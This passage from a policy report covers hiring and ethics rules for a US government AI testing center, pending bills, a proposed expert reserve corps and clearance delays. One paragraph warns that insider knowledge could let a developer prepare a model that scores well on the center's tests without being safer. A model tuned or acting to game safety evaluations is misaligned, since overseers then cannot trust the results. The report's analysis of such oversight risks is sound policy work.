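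The hardest case is the developer's next model. If the center tests it in 2028, the engineer may contact the center about that test only if the test is a new matter. Ethics officials would compare the facts, parties and confidential information, and consider how much time had passed. A separate test with its own plan and results would probably be a new matter. But if both tests are stages of one continuing agreement that the engineer helped run, officials could decide they are the same matter and the permanent bar still applies.

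The center can make this easier by defining each test's start, scope and end in writing. It should also give departing staff a list of the matters they worked on, because three years later an engineer may not remember which of 40 evaluations they helped design, and a mistake could be a crime.

Kelly, for example, left the institute for Anthropic, a company whose models the institute tests. Nothing in the public accounts suggests she broke any of these rules. If she worked personally on Anthropic's testing agreement, she could not represent the company to the government on that agreement, but she could do other work there.

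### The risks the rules leave open

A former evaluator can obey every rule and still give the developer an advantage. The engineer in the example knows how the center scores its tests, which kinds of failure its staff tend to overlook and how much time they spend on each model. Passing on the secret test questions would break the duty of secrecy, but general experience of how the team works is much harder to separate from ordinary professional skill. The developer could use that experience to prepare a model that scores well without being safer.

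Another risk arises before any job search begins. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year but has not contacted the company is not yet seeking employment under the rules, and could be lenient with the company's models without realizing it. Other developers might also hesitate to give the center confidential information if they expect its staff to join a competitor.

A longer ban on working for developers would reduce these risks, but it would also make government service less attractive. Someone who leaves an AI company for a two-year term usually needs to be able to go back. The Federal Trade Commission dropped its extra restriction on former staff partly for this reason.

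Checking evaluators' work is a better remedy for the center than a ban on moves to developers. At least two people should score any test that could delay a model's release. When an evaluator announces a move to a developer, the center should immediately end their access to test questions and other companies' data, and replace any questions that would give the developer an unfair advantage. Someone with no connection to that developer should also recheck the evaluator's recent results on its models.

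## Proposals to change the hiring rules

Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would write the center into law, and two think tanks have proposed broader changes to how the government recruits AI experts. Most proposals would make it easier to appoint people or pay them more. Fewer would speed up clearances, which usually take longer than appointments.

### Bills that would put the center in statute

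Congress has never passed a law creating the center, so the Commerce Department can rename or reorganize it without a vote. The table compares current law with the two bills that have the clearest staffing terms.

| | Current law | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts hired outside the normal rules | 15 for all of NIST | 15 for the center | 30 for all of NIST |
| Salary limit for those experts | $292,300 | $292,300 | $292,300 |
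| End of the authority | August 9, 2027 | Five years after enactment | December 30, 2035 |
| Borrowed staff | IPA loans and other routes | Talent exchanges with similar foreign centers | Signed certificates and yearly audits |
| Faster clearances for the center | None | None | None |
| Money for the center | Up to $10 million for 2026 | $20 million a year authorized, 2027–2032 | No amount in the section on the center |
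| Latest step | In force | Approved by committee, June 2026 | Referred to committee, February 2026 |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* page. Roll Call (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous. The bill would give the center its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

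The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals without following the usual laws on hiring, job classification and pay. The terms closely follow NIST's existing authority, reproduced in FindLaw's *Hiring critical technical experts*, but the center would have 15 positions of its own instead of sharing them with the rest of the agency. Fifteen is a lot for a team that Mahmood put at 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026.

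The clause limits the Secretary to 15 people "under this subsection", but the same subsection covers the center's ordinary employees. Read literally, it would cap the whole center at 15. Officials would probably not read it that way, because NIST's existing law has almost the same wording and NIST employs more than 3,000 people. Congress should still correct the wording.

Two other provisions could help with recruitment by addressing problems that higher pay alone would not fix. The center has no permanent director, and the Secretary would have to appoint one within three months. The center has also stopped publishing, and the director would be able to decide whether to publish its evaluations, although companies would have to agree before the center released their information.

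S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, comes from Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington), with two cosponsors. It would double NIST's expert places to 30 and extend the authority to the end of 2035, but not reserve any for the center. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, lists a corrected reprint in March 2026 as the last action.

Obernolte also drafted a much larger bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, combines a section on the center with rules for developers and limits on state AI laws. Cybersecurity Dive, describing what appears to be the same bill, reports that the center would get $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and could pay "critical technical experts" above the normal limits. The draft also has a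 section on attracting highly qualified experts, but that section is among provisions on labor-market data, so those experts may not be evaluators.

None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, with about seven months left on NIST's existing authority.

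### New duties without new staff

The part of S. 3952 that would establish the center has no hiring clause. It lists 17 functions for the center, including attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses and listing occupations that need AI training. The center could still hire through NIST's direct-hire authority, but it would have more work and no additional money or positions.

The same bill would require NIST and the Energy Department to run a joint testing program, which could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. That section has no hiring or clearance provisions either. It would also allow only NIST and the company itself to see a company's confidential information, which could make it harder to involve laboratory scientists in a test.

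H.R. 9363 would also do nothing to speed up clearances, though the center would need more cleared staff. The center's present mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the bill would let it agree with developers to conduct "classified or unclassified evaluations". It would require an annual report to Congress on gaps in the center's staffing, so Congress should at least learn of any shortage.

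The bill would also allow talent exchanges with similar centers in countries that are not US adversaries. The center's own staff must be US citizens, so sending an American evaluator to London may be easier than hiring a British one in Washington.

### How large the center should be

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, that would pay for about 57 people, with nothing left for computing. It is less than both the $27 million the administration has requested for 2027 and the $26 million IFP considers the minimum for a useful center.

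IFP estimates the full cost of an employee at 1.8 times the salary. By that measure, filling all 15 expert places at the maximum salary would cost about $7.9 million a year, or almost 40 percent of the authorized budget.

Many people involved want a larger center. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, supports authorizing more than $20 million. Obernolte has said the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. Mahmood proposes $50 million to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in January 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported, but he did not name a figure.

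The software industry has also asked for a stronger center. In a statement published by Sen. Young's office, the trade group SIIA supported S. 3952 and said that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the center's staff and funding. The staffing figure looks too high, since Transformer put the ratio at just over three to one in July. SIIA's support for this bill is a little odd, because the bill's section on the center would not fund any new positions.

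### A reserve corps and standing contracts

LawAI's November 2025 report addresses emergencies, such as the theft of a powerful model or a major AI-assisted cyberattack, in which the government might need outside experts within days or weeks. LawAI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on the payroll at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that the people with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government. The most ambitious of its six proposals is a *national AI reserve corps*.

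LawAI proposes a corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits whom the government would vet and clear in advance. They would train together regularly and serve for short periods in a crisis as special government employees, with pay and job protections like those of military reservists. LawAI suggests that the corps could be based in the White House, NIST, the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and considers it the only one of its proposals that might meet the need by itself.

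Mahmood proposes something similar, a *Tech Force Reserve* whose members would keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Congress could provide $100 million for a pilot at the Pentagon, covering pay and clearances. The Pentagon could start a smaller version immediately, because the legal status for such employees already exists.

Both versions would complete the slowest part of hiring, the security clearance, before an emergency. But the first members would take as long to clear as anyone else, so a corps that began recruiting in January 2027 might have few people ready for classified work before the summer. The agency in charge would also have to keep members' clearances active between emergencies.

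The conflict-of-interest rules would be harder to deal with in advance. Suppose an Anthropic model helps attackers break into a power company. Anthropic's engineers know the model best, but they have a financial interest in what the government concludes about it. A reservist from OpenAI might have to stay out too, because the finding could help a competitor. To save time, ethics officials could record each member's employer and shareholdings beforehand, but they could not easily waive a conflict before they knew what the work was. The corps should therefore recruit plenty of people from universities and nonprofits, even if company engineers know more about the newest models.

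Reservists' employers are another problem, because a developer whose model is at the center of a crisis will want its own security experts at work that week. Job protection would let reservists return to their jobs afterwards, but it would not make employers more willing to release them.

Standing contracts would give the government another source of outside help. LawAI recommends that agencies find out which of their existing contractors have relevant experts, add crisis clauses to future contracts, and pay some experts a retainer to be available immediately. A contract with several firms could also provide a pool of people who already have clearances. Using contractors would avoid most federal hiring rules, but a government employee would still have to judge the results.

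### Appointments, loans, clearances and hiring offices

LawAI's other proposals would change the ordinary machinery of hiring.

- *An inventory of experts.* Each agency would record its employees' AI skills and clearances, including who understands both AI and biology or both AI and hacking.
- *A new appointing authority.* Congress could create one for AI security experts, or OPM could add one to Schedule A without waiting for Congress. An outside expert could then do the same work as regular staff, which the present rules for experts and consultants forbid.
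- *IPA loans from companies.* Congress could let companies lend staff to agencies, as universities and some nonprofits already can, with safeguards against undue influence.
- *Faster clearances.* The government could pay for more investigators, use more interim clearances, and agree on how to treat past drug use, perhaps by looking back over fewer years.
- *Better hiring offices.* Congress could fund recruiters who understand AI and know where to find candidates.

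Mahmood's proposals overlap with these. A "Highly Qualified AI Experts" program would let the head of an agency, or its chief AI officer, appoint up to 20 people with flexible procedures and pay, as the Pentagon can for other experts. Congress could also extend the Pentagon's exchange program with private companies to civilian agencies. For the Tech Force, Mahmood suggests $50 million so that OPM could pay a third of each member's salary. With 1,000 members, that would be $50,000 each, a third of the $150,000 at the bottom of the program's expected pay range.

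The loan proposals would make it easier for an AI company engineer to help the center for nine months, because the engineer could keep the company's salary and would not have to resign. The conflict of interest would remain, however, so a loan would suit someone who builds testing software but not someone who decides whether a model passes.

Agencies already have the power to adopt some of the clearance proposals, such as greater use of interim clearances. Hiring more investigators would speed up only the investigation stage. In contractors' cases, adjudication takes even longer than investigation, so the government needs more adjudicators at least as badly. A consistent policy on past drug use would let more people apply, but it would not make a typical case much faster.

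### Which delay each proposal would remove

If the center takes 60 days to get from a job notice to an accepted offer, an engineer without a clearance would then need an estimated 153 to 349 more days to reach a first classified test in a straightforward case, for a total of 213 to 409 days.

If a new appointing authority cut the 60 days to 10, the total would still be 163 to 359 days, a reduction of 23 percent in the faster case and 12 percent in the slower one. The same authority would make a much bigger difference for an unclassified job.

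A reservist with a current clearance and SCI access would need only a classified computer account and a practice test, which might take 14 to 30 days. If the corps set up accounts during its training exercises, the reservist could start within days, soon enough to use most of a 30-day early-access window.

| Proposal | What it would speed up or improve | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
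| Inventory of experts | Finding cleared staff to borrow | The shortage of such staff |
| Reserve corps | Vetting and clearance in an emergency | Conflicts of interest, employers' own needs |
| Standing contracts | Choosing a vendor | The need for federal staff to judge results |
| New appointing authority | Selection | Clearance, ethics review |
| IPA loans from companies | The loss of an industry salary | Clearance, the employer's financial interest |
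| Faster clearances | The start of classified work | Low pay, conflicts of interest |
| Better hiring offices | Screening errors, paperwork | Clearance, pay limits |
| Higher pay | Part of the gap in salary | Clearance, stock in developers |

Some proposals would solve only one problem. Higher pay, for example, might make an engineer more willing to sell stock in an AI developer, but the engineer would still have to sell it before testing that developer's models.

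### Results from earlier special authorities

Congress has created many exceptions to the hiring rules for technical agencies, but there is little evidence on how well they worked. For example, the Energy Department's under secretary for science can appoint up to 60 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the civil-service laws, according to CustomsMobile's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*. Their base salary can reach Level II of the Executive Schedule, which is $228,000 in 2026. The law shows that Congress will accept such an arrangement at a civilian research agency, and for four times as many people as H.R. 9363 allows, but not whether the department filled the positions or hired better scientists.

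The better evidence comes from programs that tracked hiring numbers. By 2011, agencies had filled almost none of the 800 possible critical-pay positions, which shows that a generous pay authority can go unused for years. In 2026, both CISA and the agencies using the Tech Force selected people faster than they could get them started in their jobs.

If Congress creates new positions for evaluators, it should also require annual reporting on how many the center filled, how long each stage of hiring took, how many candidates declined and why, and how many recruits were still there after two years. These figures would fit naturally in the annual report in H.R. 9363.

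### Cost, influence, fairness and security

Of the objections to the reserve corps, cost is the easiest to answer. Top Secret investigations for 100 reservists would cost $589,000 at current prices. If each reservist trained for 20 days a year at $625 a day, the 2025 limit for experts, their pay would add $1.25 million a year. Employing 100 technical staff permanently would cost about $35 million. The corps would also need managers, secure rooms and travel money, but it would still be far cheaper. It could not replace a permanent team, however, because developers release new models that need testing all year.

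Opening IPA loans to companies would add to the existing concern about outside influence through loaned staff. S. 3952 takes a stricter approach. Before a "temporary fellow" worked on AI under the act, the fellow and the agency head would have to certify that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions. The agency's inspector general would report every year on how many fellows the agency used, what they did and who paid them. The Great American AI Act draft has a section with the same title as this section of S. 3952.

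These audits would provide useful information about who pays. But the definition covers contractors, consultants and anyone else who is not a federal employee, so the Commerce Secretary might have to sign a certificate for each guest researcher and each contractor's engineer. That could easily add weeks to arrangements that agencies use to save time. Congress could let the center's director sign instead. Another bill, the EPIC Act, proposes a NIST Foundation, which needs similar disclosure rules because companies and philanthropies could use it to fund fellowships at the center. IFP supports the foundation as an addition to public money, not a substitute for it.

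Special appointing authorities also weaken the protections against favoritism. Under H.R. 9363, a political appointee could fill up to 15 well-paid jobs without advertising them or ranking the candidates. With 15 jobs the risk is limited, but Mahmood's program would allow 20 in each agency, or 480 across two dozen agencies. Agencies could reduce the risk and keep most of the speed by having at least two technical employees test each candidate and record their scores, which would take a few days. Candidates might also welcome the testing, because a job that depends on one official's approval can be lost when that official changes their mind.

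Relaxed clearance standards carry a different risk, because one disloyal evaluator with access to an unreleased model, working hacking tools and intelligence about foreign attackers could do enormous damage. LawAI would limit exceptions for past drug use to people whose skills are critical and who pose little risk. That seems reasonable, since using marijuana a few times several years ago is weak evidence that someone would sell secrets. Interim clearances are riskier because they give people access before officials finish vetting them. The government could avoid both risks by hiring more investigators and adjudicators, which would shorten the wait without changing the standard.

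### Relying on outside auditors

Another proposal would reduce the government's need for its own evaluators. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that a federal clearinghouse should accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees but could not choose their own auditor. Garcia and Siegel Singh also think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so outside auditors might be better protected from political pressure.

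Auditors could pay market salaries and hire non-citizens for unclassified work. Auditors would still need clearances for classified tests, and they would compete with the center for the same people. The clearinghouse would also need technical staff who could recognize a bad audit. It could take over some of the center's routine testing, but probably not the center's work with the intelligence agencies.

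### Changes that need no new law

With Congress stalled, the executive branch could make several of these changes on its own. OPM could write a Schedule A authority for AI security experts, and agencies could start their inventories of cleared staff now. An inventory would cost little and could help the center almost immediately by showing which agencies have cleared evaluators to lend.

The Commerce Department can also redirect some money. IFP estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's main research account of roughly $1.1 billion is flexible. Raising the center's budget from $15 million to the $26 million minimum would take $11 million from other NIST programs, or about 1.4 percent of the flexible money. Other agencies could also pay the center to run evaluations for them. IFP regards such payments and loans of staff as stopgaps that could not sustain even a minimal center, and it wants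 the administration to request about $84 million for fiscal year 2028.
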